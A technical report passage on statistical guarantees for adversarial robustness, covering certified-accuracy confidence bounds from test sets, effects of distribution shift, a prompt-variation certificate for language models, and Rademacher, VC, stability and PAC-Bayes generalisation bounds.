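In the ImageNet experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the classifier correctly labeled and certified about 245 of 500 photographs (49%) at radius 0.5. Another 500 photographs would probably have given a different count. Anyone who plans to use the classifier needs the population certified accuracy $\pi$, the probability that it correctly labels and certifies a new photograph from the data distribution at this radius. This equals one minus the certified risk. The 49% is an estimate of $\pi$, and if the photographs are drawn independently, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution.

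### How far off 500 photographs can be

The exact interval for $\pi$ comes from the Clopper-Pearson calculation that CERTIFY applies to votes, but here the trials are photographs instead of noisy copies, and each end of the interval is allowed a 2.5% chance of failure. Hoeffding's inequality is easier to compute but gives a wider interval. An auditor who only wants to bound the risk from above needs just the lower limit on $\pi$, which can then be allowed the full 5% chance of failure.

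| 95% confidence | 245 of 500 | 4,900 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact interval | 44.5% to 53.5% | 48.0% to 50.0% |
| Hoeffding interval | 42.9% to 55.1% | 47.6% to 50.4% |
| Exact lower limit only | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Hoeffding lower limit only | 43.5% | 47.8% |

At 110 seconds per photograph, 500 photographs take 15 hours on one graphics card and 10,000 take about 300 hours. Small samples remain common because of this computing time. Delattre and colleagues, for example, used 500 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 2025.

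Using fewer noisy copies of more photographs can raise the lower limit without more computing time. With 10,000 copies each instead of 100,000, an auditor could certify 5,000 photographs in those 15 hours. A photograph would then need about 98.2% of the votes for a certificate at radius 0.5, up from 97.9%. Certified accuracy falls by 18 points between radius 0 and radius 0.5, which suggests that the stricter requirement would lower certified accuracy by less than one point. The larger sample would raise the lower limit by about 2.6 points.

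Comparing two classifiers is a different problem because both are tested on the same photographs. At radius 0.5, the classifier with noise level 0.25 scores 49% and the one with 0.50 scores 46%, a difference of 15 photographs. If they disagree on only those 15, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance between equally good classifiers. If they disagree on 105, split 60 to 45, it would arise about 17% of the time. The two percentages are the same in both cases, so the comparison requires both classifiers' results on each photograph.

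### Adding the smoothing noise

The limit of 45.2% applies to what CERTIFY reports, and some of its certificates may be false. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the smoothed classifier is correct at a new photograph and at every point within the radius, so that $1-\theta$ is its adversarial risk. Call a photograph good if it meets this condition and bad otherwise. At a bad photograph, CERTIFY reports a success with probability at most $\alpha$. Let $L$ be a lower limit for $\pi$ with confidence $1-\delta$. Then

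$$\pi = \Pr[\text{success and good}] + \Pr[\text{success and bad}],$$

$$\pi \le \theta + \alpha,$$

$$\theta \ge \pi - \alpha \ge L - \alpha \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

For the 500 photographs, $L$ is 45.2% and $\alpha$ is 0.1%. With 95% confidence, the smoothed classifier is therefore correct everywhere within radius 0.5 on at least 45.1% of the population, so its adversarial risk at that radius is at most 54.9%.

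The confidence level already covers both sources of randomness, because each trial draws a photograph and then its noise, and $\pi$ is the probability of success over both draws. No separate allowance for unlucky noise is necessary, since $\alpha$ enters only as a limit on how many successes are false on average. The alternative is to bound the approximate certified accuracy first, as Cohen and colleagues' appendix does for a fixed test set, and then to allow for sampling. This gives at least 240 good photographs among the 500 and a population value of at least 44.2%, which is valid but almost a percentage point lower than the direct bound.

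The subtraction hardly matters at 45%, but it does when the risk must be very small. With $\alpha = 0.001$, no test set can bring the bound on the risk below 0.1%. To show a risk of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, an auditor could lower $\alpha$ to 0.0001 and would then need 3,328 successes in a row.

Here is the claim in the six fields:

| Field | Population bound |
|---|---|
| Classifier | The vote over infinitely many noisy copies, at a noise level of 0.25 |
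| Perturbations | Any change of Euclidean length below 0.5 |
| Event | The answer stays the same and is correct, except on at most 54.9% of inputs |
| Inputs | The average input from the distribution behind the test set |
| Probability | Over the test photographs and their smoothing noise |
| Confidence | 95% |

This is a bound on adversarial risk, and it requires no assumption about how the network learned. But because it bounds an average, it adds no guarantee for a particular new photograph, so CERTIFY must still be run on that photograph.

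### What the bound assumes

The photographs must be independent draws from the distribution the classifier will face. Cohen and colleagues took every hundredth photograph of the ImageNet validation set, which is not a random draw. If the files were in random order, this method makes no difference. If they were sorted by class, with 50 photographs per class, the sample would contain one photograph from every second class and none from the other 500. Choosing the 500 photographs with a random number generator is easy and avoids this problem.

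Dependence between inputs can also reduce the effective sample size. Suppose an auditor certifies 500 video frames, taken from 50 clips of ten nearly identical frames each. The effective sample size is close to 50, so the interval extends about 14 percentage points on either side of the estimate instead of 4. The auditor should draw clips at random and use one frame from each. Each image also needs its own noise, because one unlucky draw of shared noise could produce many false certificates at once.

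The classifier and its noise level must be fixed before anyone looks at the test results. Suppose 20 networks all have a true certified accuracy of 49%, and their errors on the test photographs are independent. The best will score about 53% on 500 photographs by luck. In practice the effect is smaller, because the networks are tested on the same photographs and their errors are usually correlated.

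A union bound covers this. If the auditor computes each of $K$ lower limits with a failure probability of $0.05/K$, all of them hold together with 95% confidence, including the one for whichever network comes out best. The table shows the resulting bound on $\theta$ when the best network scores 49%:

| Networks compared | 500 photographs | 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 48.1% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 47.8% |
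| 20 | 42.6% | 47.5% |
| 1,000 | 40.2% | 47.0% |

The penalty grows slowly with $K$ because it depends on the logarithm of $K$. The row for three networks applies to the 49% figure, which is the best result from three noise levels.

$K$ must count every network that could have been chosen. That number is hard to know when researchers look at test results, design a new network in response and test again. Choosing the settings on separate validation data avoids the problem. If a test set has already been used repeatedly, the clean solution is to use a fresh one.

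The bound also holds at one radius only, while papers usually plot a whole curve. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between a distribution and a sample from it, and certified accuracy as a function of the radius is a curve of this kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the test curve exceeds the population curve by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

at every radius simultaneously. For 500 photographs and 95% confidence, this is 5.5 points, which is exactly what Hoeffding's inequality charges for a single radius. The whole curve therefore costs nothing extra compared with Hoeffding, and about 1.7 points compared with the exact limit. Subtracting $\alpha$ works at every radius too, because a bad photograph has at most that chance of success at any radius.

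Together, the two repairs can correct the summary table by Cohen and colleagues. Dividing $\delta$ among the three noise levels raises the margin to 6.4 points, and accounting for $\alpha$ adds another 0.1 points.

| Radius | Best result on 500 photographs | Population bound, all rows together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 42.5% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 30.5% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 12.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 5.5% |

The value in the last row falls by more than half. Exact binomial limits do better at small percentages. Splitting the 5% over the 12 combinations of noise level and radius gives 8.4% at radius 3.0.

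### When the new data are different

These margins don't cover a change in the distribution, which replication studies show can be the larger problem. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set that matched the original data distribution as closely as they could. Ordinary accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of networks, whereas sampling error on 10,000 images accounts for about one point.

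Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to small natural differences between the two sets of images, rather than to years of choosing networks on the same CIFAR-10 test set. Newer networks had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, yet they lost less accuracy than older ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the experiment to ImageNet and found the same pattern. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the ranking of the networks stayed almost exactly the same.

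These studies measured ordinary accuracy, and a drop there need not produce an equal drop in certified accuracy. An interval of plus or minus one percentage point, computed from an old benchmark, can be correct for the distribution behind that benchmark and still miss the value on newly collected images by several points. The ranking of certified classifiers is probably more stable than their certified accuracies.

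Larger shifts have a larger effect, at least in some cases. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) tested smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with added corruptions. Their certified robustness, measured by average certified radius, fell by up to 56% on corruptions that alter the coarser features of an image. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), however, found that much of the certified robustness of smoothed classifiers carried over to unseen domains. It attributes this to training on distorted images, which teaches a network to ignore the distortions even in images from other sources. How much a certified figure changes thus depends on the shift, and can't be determined from a sample of the old distribution.

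A certificate is as valid for a foggy photograph as for a clear one. Fog changes only the percentage of photographs that get a certificate.

If something is known about the shift, the certified curve itself limits the damage. Suppose each new input is an old one moved by some distance, with the same true label, and the average distance is $\epsilon$. By Markov's inequality, at most a share $\epsilon/s$ of inputs move further than $s$. Any other input that was good at radius $r$ is still good at radius $r-s$, so

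$$\theta_{\text{new}}(r-s) \;\ge\; \theta_{\text{old}}(r) - \frac{\epsilon}{s}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, $s = 0.25$ and an average movement of 0.02, the bound of 45.1% at radius 0.5 becomes 37.1% at radius 0.25. Real shifts are far larger than 0.02. Brightening every pixel of an ImageNet photograph by one of its 256 levels is invisible, but it moves the image a distance of 1.5, which is three times the radius of 0.5.

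*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) avoids this difficulty by choosing a distance that suits the shift. It randomly shifts each input, as smoothing does with noise, and bounds the change in the smoothed model's accuracy as a function of the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. This is the smallest average distance inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The guarantee requires a limit only on this average, so individual inputs may move any distance, but someone still has to justify the limit before the new data arrive.

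### The same step for language models

The step from certified examples to a population also works for other kinds of certificate. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, applied it to harmless variations in prompts. They tested three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on classification tasks, changing either a prompt's layout or its text, for example with typing errors and invisible characters. Each task had 200 examples, each with 200 random variations.

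Their certificate for one example compares its margin, measured as the distance to the decision boundary, with the average shift that random variations cause plus an allowance for spread. If the margin is large enough, the model answers a random variation correctly with probability at least $1-\phi$, where $\phi$ is 0.1. If $s$ of $m$ independently drawn examples get this certificate, then with probability at least $1-\psi$ over the draw of the examples, the model answers a random variation of a new example correctly with probability at least

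$$(1-\phi)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{s}{m} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\psi)}{2m}}\right\}.$$

The square-root term is the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. The factor $1-\phi$ replaces the subtraction of $\alpha$ because even a correctly certified example may fail on a tenth of its variations.

The best result came from the Qwen model on the task of choosing titles for short stories under layout changes. Zhou and colleagues first adjusted the model's output scores to cancel the average shift. After that, 94.3% of the examples had a certificate, the bound was 70.2% at $\psi = 0.05$, and the measured accuracy on variations was 100%.

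That bound doesn't match the description of the experiment. Zhou and colleagues describe a hold-out set of 30 examples (15% of the total), which can't give a bound above 67.7% even if every example has a certificate. The formula gives 70.2% for 66 certified examples out of 70, and 70 is the size of their separate test split. With 30 examples and the same certified share, the bound would be 62.5%.

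With only 70 examples, the margin is 16.2 points, so the bound is zero unless at least 12 examples have a certificate. In the version based on Chebyshev's inequality, which certifies the most examples, the bound was zero for 24 of the 35 combinations of task, model and type of variation before the adjustment and for 16 after it. An exact binomial limit would have raised the best result from 70.2% to 78.7%.

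The certificates also depend on the range in which the random shifts fall. Zhou and colleagues estimated that range from half of the variations, but the formula makes no allowance for error in the estimate. Their check on the other half is reassuring, since accuracy on variations of certified examples was near 100% and never below the guaranteed 90%.

The variations are random (hence "non-adversarial" in the title), which is a more basic difference from the ImageNet bound. A certified prompt may fail on up to 10% of its variations, and an attacker can keep trying. If 10% do fail, 50 random attempts will find a failure with probability 99.5%. The 70.2% is an average over both prompts and variations, so it does not bound adversarial risk.

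## Bounding adversarial risk from training data: complexity measures

The population bound from a test set holds only if the classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the results. Training data can't meet that condition because training searches for the classifier that does best on that data, so the score on it is too favourable.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training, the usual way to make a network harder to attack, alters each training image with an attack and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a CIFAR-10 network trained this way that withstood attack on about 96% of its training images but only 47% of test images. Estimating adversarial risk from the training images would give about 4%, when the risk is at least about 53%.

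Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the test figure can also get worse as training goes on. With ordinary training, people usually train for as long as they can, because test error keeps falling or stays flat. In adversarial training, the error under attack kept falling on the training set, but on the test set it reached a minimum and then rose. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. The table shows the share of test images on which their attack succeeded, at the best moment of training and at the end, when each pixel may change by up to the stated amount:

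| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Best moment | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, and the network kept improving on the training set, so neither measure showed the problem. Rice and colleagues point out that this differs from learning to resist only a weak attack, which a stronger attack on the training images would reveal.

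The remedy is to hold out some data. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and stopped training a smaller network at its best result on them. Its test error under attack was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best checkpoint chosen using the test set. Stopping early also changed the ranking of methods. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint, had an error of 42.3%, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 43.4% for a newer method under the same attack.

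Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, put the robust accuracy of improved methods at around 80% on training images and 60% on test images. A guarantee based on training data needs a proven limit on the gap between these two figures.

### The standard bound

Let $\hat R_r(f)$ be the average adversarial loss of a classifier $f$ on $n$ training examples. For one classifier chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between $\hat R_r(f)$ and the adversarial risk $R_r(f)$. Nobody knows in advance which classifier training will return, so the proof limits the largest gap over the whole family $\mathcal F$ from which training chooses:

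$$G = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\big(R_r(f) - \hat R_r(f)\big).$$

The proof has three steps.

1. Replacing one training example changes $\hat R_r(f)$ by at most $1/n$, so it changes $G$ by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to quantities of this kind, shows that $G$ exceeds its mean by more than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta/2$.
2. To limit the mean of $G$, imagine a second sample of $n$ fresh examples. The risk is the expected average loss on this second sample, so $G$ is on average no larger than the largest difference between the two samples' losses. Both samples come from the same distribution, so exchanging an example in one with its counterpart in the other makes no difference on average. A coin flip can decide each exchange. Treating the two samples separately then gives twice the quantity below.
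3. That quantity is an average over all possible training samples. Replacing it with its value on the actual sample costs two more terms of the size in step 1, with a further failure probability of $\delta/2$.

The quantity is the Rademacher complexity of the adversarial losses:

$$\mathfrak R = \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\tilde\ell_f(x_i,y_i)\right].$$

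Here $\tilde\ell_f$ is the adversarial loss of $f$, and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a coin. It measures how well the family can match its pattern of failures to pure noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every $f$ in the family then satisfies

$$R_r(f) \;\le\; \hat R_r(f) + 2\,\mathfrak R + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A family with one member has a complexity of 0, because a single fixed pattern of losses matches random signs no better than chance. If a family can produce any pattern of failures on the training inputs, some member fails exactly where the random sign is $+1$. On average, that is half the examples, so $\mathfrak R = 1/2$ and the bound is at least 1, which makes it vacuous.

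The 0-or-1 loss is awkward in calculations because it is discontinuous, so bounds usually replace it with a loss that is 1 when the worst-case margin is zero or below and falls linearly to 0 at a chosen margin $\gamma$. This loss is never smaller than the 0-or-1 loss, so a bound on it also bounds adversarial risk. The first term of the bound becomes the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is at most $\gamma$, and the complexity of the margins themselves is multiplied by $1/\gamma$.

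### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, the worst-case margin has an exact formula. The classifier returns the sign of $w\cdot x$, and its margin is $y\,(w\cdot x)$. An attacker who may change each coordinate by up to $r$ moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight. Coordinate $i$ then costs the classifier $r|w_i|$, so

$$\min_{x'\in B_r(x)} y\,(w\cdot x') \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x) - r\sum_i |w_i|.$$

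The attack is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker's limit is on Euclidean distance instead, the penalty is $r$ times the Euclidean length of $w$.

Yin and colleagues and, independently, Khim and Loh (2018) used this formula to bound the complexity under attack. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to other distances and halved the extra term. Suppose $w$ has Euclidean length at most $W$ and the inputs have $d$ coordinates. A per-coordinate attack of size $r$ then adds at most

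$$\frac{r\,W\sqrt d}{2\sqrt n}$$

to the complexity without an attacker. The $\sqrt d$ arises because a weight vector of length $W$ can have absolute values that add up to $W\sqrt d$. No better proof can remove it, since Awasthi and colleagues also showed that the complexity under attack is at least $1/\sqrt2$ times this term. The dimension does disappear if the attacker has a Euclidean limit, or if a limit on the sum of absolute weights replaces the one on length.

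For example, suppose images have 784 pixels and Euclidean length at most 10, the weights have length at most 1, the margin threshold is $\gamma = 1$, and there are 10,000 training examples. The complexity without an attacker is then at most $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$. At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound is 0.041.

| Attacker | Complexity | Twice the complexity | Total added to the training figure |
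|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.200 | 24.1 points |
| Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.205 | 24.6 points |
| Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 0.114 | 0.228 | 26.9 points |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | 0.142 | 0.284 | 32.5 points |

If 5% of the training examples have a worst-case margin of 1 or less when each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the adversarial risk is at most 31.9%. This guarantee is valid but loose, since a held-out test of only 1,000 inputs with 5% failures would give a bound of 6.3%. Reducing the added 26.9 points to 5 would take about 290,000 training examples, because the added terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

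The attack contributes only 2.8 of the 26.9 points. It increases the bound more through the first term. If the weights are spread evenly over all 784 pixels, their absolute values add up to 28, so the attacker lowers every margin by 2.8. If they are spread evenly over 100 pixels, their absolute values add up to 10, and the attacker lowers every margin by 1.0.

Here is the claim in the six fields:

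| Field | Bound from training data |
|---|---|
| Classifier | The trained linear classifier, or any other with weights of length at most 1 |
| Perturbations | A change of up to 0.1 in each of 784 pixels |
| Event | The answer stays the same and is correct, except on at most 31.9% of inputs |
| Inputs | The average input from the distribution behind the training sample |
| Probability | Over the draw of the 10,000 training examples |
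| Confidence | 95% |

The bound holds for every classifier in the family, so it needs no correction when the classifier is trained on the same data. The analyst must still fix the limit on the weights and the threshold $\gamma$ before seeing the data, or divide the 5% failure probability among the values tried.

Yin and colleagues checked both predictions on handwritten digits. Linear classifiers trained on 1,000 digits had a larger gap between training and test error under attack when the images had more pixels. Penalizing the absolute values of the weights made the gap smaller. They resized the images so that their Euclidean length stayed the same, which halves the pixel values each time the number of pixels quadruples. The attacker could still change each pixel by the same amount, so part of the effect of dimension comes from the attack being stronger relative to the pixel values.

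Shrinking the gap also doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that training with a penalty on the weights' absolute values gave a final test error under attack of 53.0%, compared with 46.9% for stopping early. A strong enough penalty closes the gap by making the network worse on the training set too.

### How many examples robustness needs

VC dimension, introduced earlier in this report to measure how finely a collection of groups can divide the inputs, is an older measure of a family's size. Without an attacker, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a large enough sample gives a good estimate of every member's error. Linear classifiers on 784 pixels have a VC dimension of 785, and Cullina and others (2018) proved that this doesn't increase when an attacker may move the points.

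This is consistent with the $\sqrt d$ that an attack adds to Rademacher complexity, because a VC bound already depends on the number of pixels without an attack. A bound based on the length of the weights doesn't, so there the attack introduces the dependence on dimension. Yin and colleagues don't think the VC result explains the poor test results of adversarial training.

For other families, an attack can make robust learning impossible for any proper learner, meaning one that must return a member of the family. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) constructs such a family with a VC dimension of at most 1, which is low enough to be learnable without an attack. Adversarial training is a proper learner when it returns a network of the chosen design.

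A simplified version of the construction shows why. It uses 300 inputs, all with true label $+1$, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Every classifier in the family labels all 300 correctly, but each has 100 weak inputs, which an attacker can perturb to reach a hidden point where the classifier returns $-1$. The family has one classifier for each possible choice of 100 weak inputs, and no two classifiers share a hidden point. At most one classifier therefore returns $-1$ at any given point, so no two points can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is 1.

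Now suppose that only 200 of the 300 inputs ever occur. One classifier has all its weak inputs among the 100 that never occur, so its adversarial risk is zero. A learner that has seen 100 training examples knows at most 100 of the inputs that occur. At best, it can put its 100 weak inputs among the 200 or more it hasn't seen, and at least half of those also occur. If the set of occurring inputs was chosen at random, the learner's classifier has an average adversarial risk of at least 25%. The same construction with larger numbers shows that no fixed sample size is always enough.

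An improper learner, which may return a classifier outside the family, can solve this task without any data by always answering $+1$. The same paper proves that for any family with finite VC dimension and any perturbation set, some improper learner succeeds. According to the thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), the number of examples this method needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

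The construction is artificial, and nothing suggests that photographs behave like it, but it shows that a finite VC dimension alone can't justify a claim about a classifier produced by adversarial training.

A simpler example suggests that robustness can require more data in ordinary settings too. Schmidt and others (2018) studied two classes that form round clouds of points (Gaussian distributions) in $d$ dimensions. According to Yin and colleagues, telling the classes apart without an attacker takes a number of examples that does not grow with $d$, but a per-coordinate attacker raises the requirement to the order of $\sqrt d$. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. However, $\sqrt d$ describes only how the requirement grows, and real images are not Gaussian clouds.

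Experiments by Rice and colleagues agree with the general direction. They added 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to CIFAR-10 training. Together with early stopping, this lowered test error under attack from 46.7% to 40.2%. None of the other remedies they tried improved much on early stopping alone.

### Why the bounds fail for deep networks

Extending the linear bound to neural networks was hard because the worst perturbation of a training input depends on the network. Standard proofs replace the infinite family of networks with a finite list and compare each network with a near neighbour on the list at the same training inputs. Under attack, the two networks are evaluated at different points, so this comparison no longer applies directly.

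Xiao and colleagues solved this with one common point. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the losses of two networks, with worst inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the same perturbation set, and suppose that the first network has the higher worst loss. Since $x_2$ is the worst input for the second network, $h_2(x_2) \ge h_2(x_1)$, and therefore

$$h_1(x_1) - h_2(x_2) \;\le\; h_1(x_1) - h_2(x_1).$$

The right side compares both networks at $x_1$. Their bound on the complexity term for networks with several labels then has explicit constants. For a Euclidean attacker and ReLU units, it is

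$$2\,\mathfrak R \;\le\; \frac{96\,(B+r)}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{N\ln(3l)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{l} M_j,$$

where $B$ is the largest length of an input, $N$ the number of weights, $l$ the number of layers and $M_j$ the limit on the length of layer $j$'s weights, taken as one long vector.

Consider a small digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs, trained on 60,000 images. It has 89,400 weights. No margin can exceed $\sqrt2\,B\prod M_j$, and if $\gamma$ is larger than every margin, the first term of the bound is already 1. So the most favourable useful choice of $\gamma$ is that maximum, which cancels the product of norms. What remains is at least

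$$\frac{96}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{89{,}400\times\ln 9}}{\sqrt{60{,}000}} \approx 123.$$

The bound is therefore above 100 for any weights the network could have, even though it bounds a probability. Bringing the bound below 1 would take about 900 million training images.

The attacker isn't the main cause of the large complexity term. Yin and colleagues quote an earlier bound by Bartlett and others (2017) for networks without an attacker. The same kind of calculation with that bound gives a complexity term of at least 89 for a three-layer network of similar size with one output and 60,000 examples.

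Trained networks do much worse than this best case, because their margins are far below the maximum. The product of norms is the layer-by-layer shortcut that gave a Lipschitz constant of 4 instead of 2 for the two-unit network. In a 16-layer network with a norm of 3 per layer, the product is 43 million. Xiao and colleagues report that their bound exceeds a billion for VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

Better proofs have helped a little. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reduced the dependence on the network's width to a logarithm. Its bound is still a product of norms, and it matches one by Bartlett and others except that the largest length of an attacked input replaces the largest length of an input. For 784-pixel images of length 10, where an attack may change each pixel by up to 0.1, this factor rises from 10 to 12.8.

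If a family of networks can fit random labels, as large networks can, its true Rademacher complexity is close to the value at which the bound becomes vacuous, so a sharper estimate of that complexity wouldn't be enough. Avoiding this requires a smaller family or an argument about the networks that training finds.

The first term is also an obstacle because it requires the true adversarial loss on the training set. A formula gives this loss for linear classifiers. For a deep network, the 4% training error under attack is only a lower bound on it, so the first term has to be the certified risk on the training set.

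### Algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability gives a bound based on the training procedure instead of the complexity of the family. Suppose replacing any one training example changes the loss of the resulting classifier, on any input, by at most $\beta$. Then the expected gap between the risk and the training loss is also at most $\beta$, because a procedure that depends little on each example can't have memorised the sample.

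Attacks make stability harder to prove. In the linear case, the attacker's penalty on one weight is $r|w_i|$, whose slope jumps from $-r$ to $r$ as the weight passes zero. If two training runs differ in one example, their values for this weight may be nearly equal but on opposite sides of zero, and the penalty's gradients then differ by $2r$. These differences can add up over many steps. Yin and colleagues list stability, along with VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, among the traditional techniques that have produced vacuous bounds for deep networks even without attacks.

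### What the bounds still explain

A bound that is far too large can still show which properties of a network correlate with a large generalisation gap. Xiao and colleagues split their bound into one factor that depends on the data and architecture and another that depends on the trained network, which is the product of its weight norms divided by its margin. In their experiments, the second factor was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and larger weight norms correlated with a larger gap under attack. This offers a partial explanation for why adversarial training generalises worse, but it is a correlation across trained networks and doesn't give a percentage for any single network.

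Awasthi and colleagues also conclude that a linear classifier facing a per-coordinate attacker should have a limit on the sum of its absolute weights, because any other kind of limit in the range they study makes the risk bound depend on the input dimension.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent complexity results mostly describe how the gap grows. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) studies networks whose layers copy the steps of an iterative optimisation algorithm, and gives the rate at which its bound grows with the number of layers and the size of the attack. Its theorem assumes the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, so even a small value of the bound wouldn't limit adversarial risk.

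*Concave Certificates* (2026) measured the gap for convolutional networks trained on 1,000 digits, also with one-step attacks. The gap didn't grow sharply with more or wider layers, contrary to what norm-based bounds would predict. It was larger for images of 196 pixels than for bigger ones, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found for linear classifiers. The two experiments used different models and attacks, so neither settles how dimension affects deep networks.

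*From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) obtains bounds below 1 on the ordinary risk of deep networks that are trained on handwritten digits and have far more weights than training examples. It uses differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of each example and so resembles stability-based approaches. These bounds cover only unaltered inputs, so they don't bound risk under attack.

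No complexity bound from these two years seems to give a figure below 1 for the adversarial risk of deep networks. The figures below 1 come from PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to the average risk of a randomly drawn network and work best when the network is smoothed with noise.

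## Bounds tight enough to report: PAC-Bayes with smoothed networks

Norm bounds exceed 1 partly because they must hold for every network that training could have returned. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds depend instead on how far training moved from a starting point fixed in advance. However, they cover a random classifier, which draws its weights from a probability distribution.

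### A price for leaving the prior

A PAC-Bayes bound starts with a prior $Q_0$, a distribution over network weights that the analyst fixes before seeing the data used for the bound. Training then produces the posterior $Q$, a distribution that may depend on those data. In practice both are usually Gaussian, each centered on a particular set of weights. Any prior gives a valid bound, so it doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs, but a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose.

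The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0) = \mathbb E_{W\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(W)}{Q_0(W)}\right].$$

If the prior gives equal weight to $K$ networks and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, the KL divergence is $\ln K$, the same term that appears in a union bound over $K$ networks.

If the prior and posterior are both Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ for every weight, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2s^2$. In a network with 4.8 million weights, a KL of 5,000 means training moved a typical weight less than 5% of $s$ from the prior's centre. This limit is tight, so the choice of prior matters a great deal.

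### The inverted-KL bound

Let $\hat L$ be the average loss on $n$ training examples and $L$ the population risk, both averaged over networks drawn from $Q$. For two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, let

$$\mathrm{kl}(a,b) = a\ln\frac ab + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat L, L) \;\le\; c = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

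The bound on the risk is the largest $L$ that satisfies this inequality.

The proof begins with a single network $W$ that does not depend on the sample. If $\hat R(W)$ is its training loss and $R(W)$ its risk, the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(W),R(W))}$ over possible training samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. Averaging over the prior as well keeps this limit, because the prior doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the prior average on the actual sample is therefore at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$, except with probability $\delta$. A general inequality then moves the result from the prior to any posterior. For every function $\varphi$ of the weights,

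$$\mathbb E_Q[\varphi] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0) + \ln \mathbb E_{Q_0}[e^{\varphi}].$$

Setting $\varphi = n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R,R)$ gives the theorem, since kl is convex and the kl of two averages is at most the average kl.

With 60,000 training examples, an average loss of 0.10, a KL divergence of 5,000 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is $\ln(2\times 244.9/0.05) = 9.19$, so $c = 5{,}009.19/60{,}000 = 0.0835$. No formula gives the largest $L$ directly, but Newton's method finds it quickly. Starting from $\hat L + \sqrt{c/2} = 0.304$, which is itself a valid, looser bound, it gives 0.266 and then 0.263. As a check, $\mathrm{kl}(0.10, 0.2634) = -0.0969 + 0.1803$, which equals 0.0835 up to rounding. The risk is therefore at most 26.3%.

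The table shows the same calculation for other KL divergences:

| KL divergence | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% |
| 500 | 14.4% |
| 5,000 | 26.3% |
| 20,000 | 47.8% |
| 50,000 | 71.3% |

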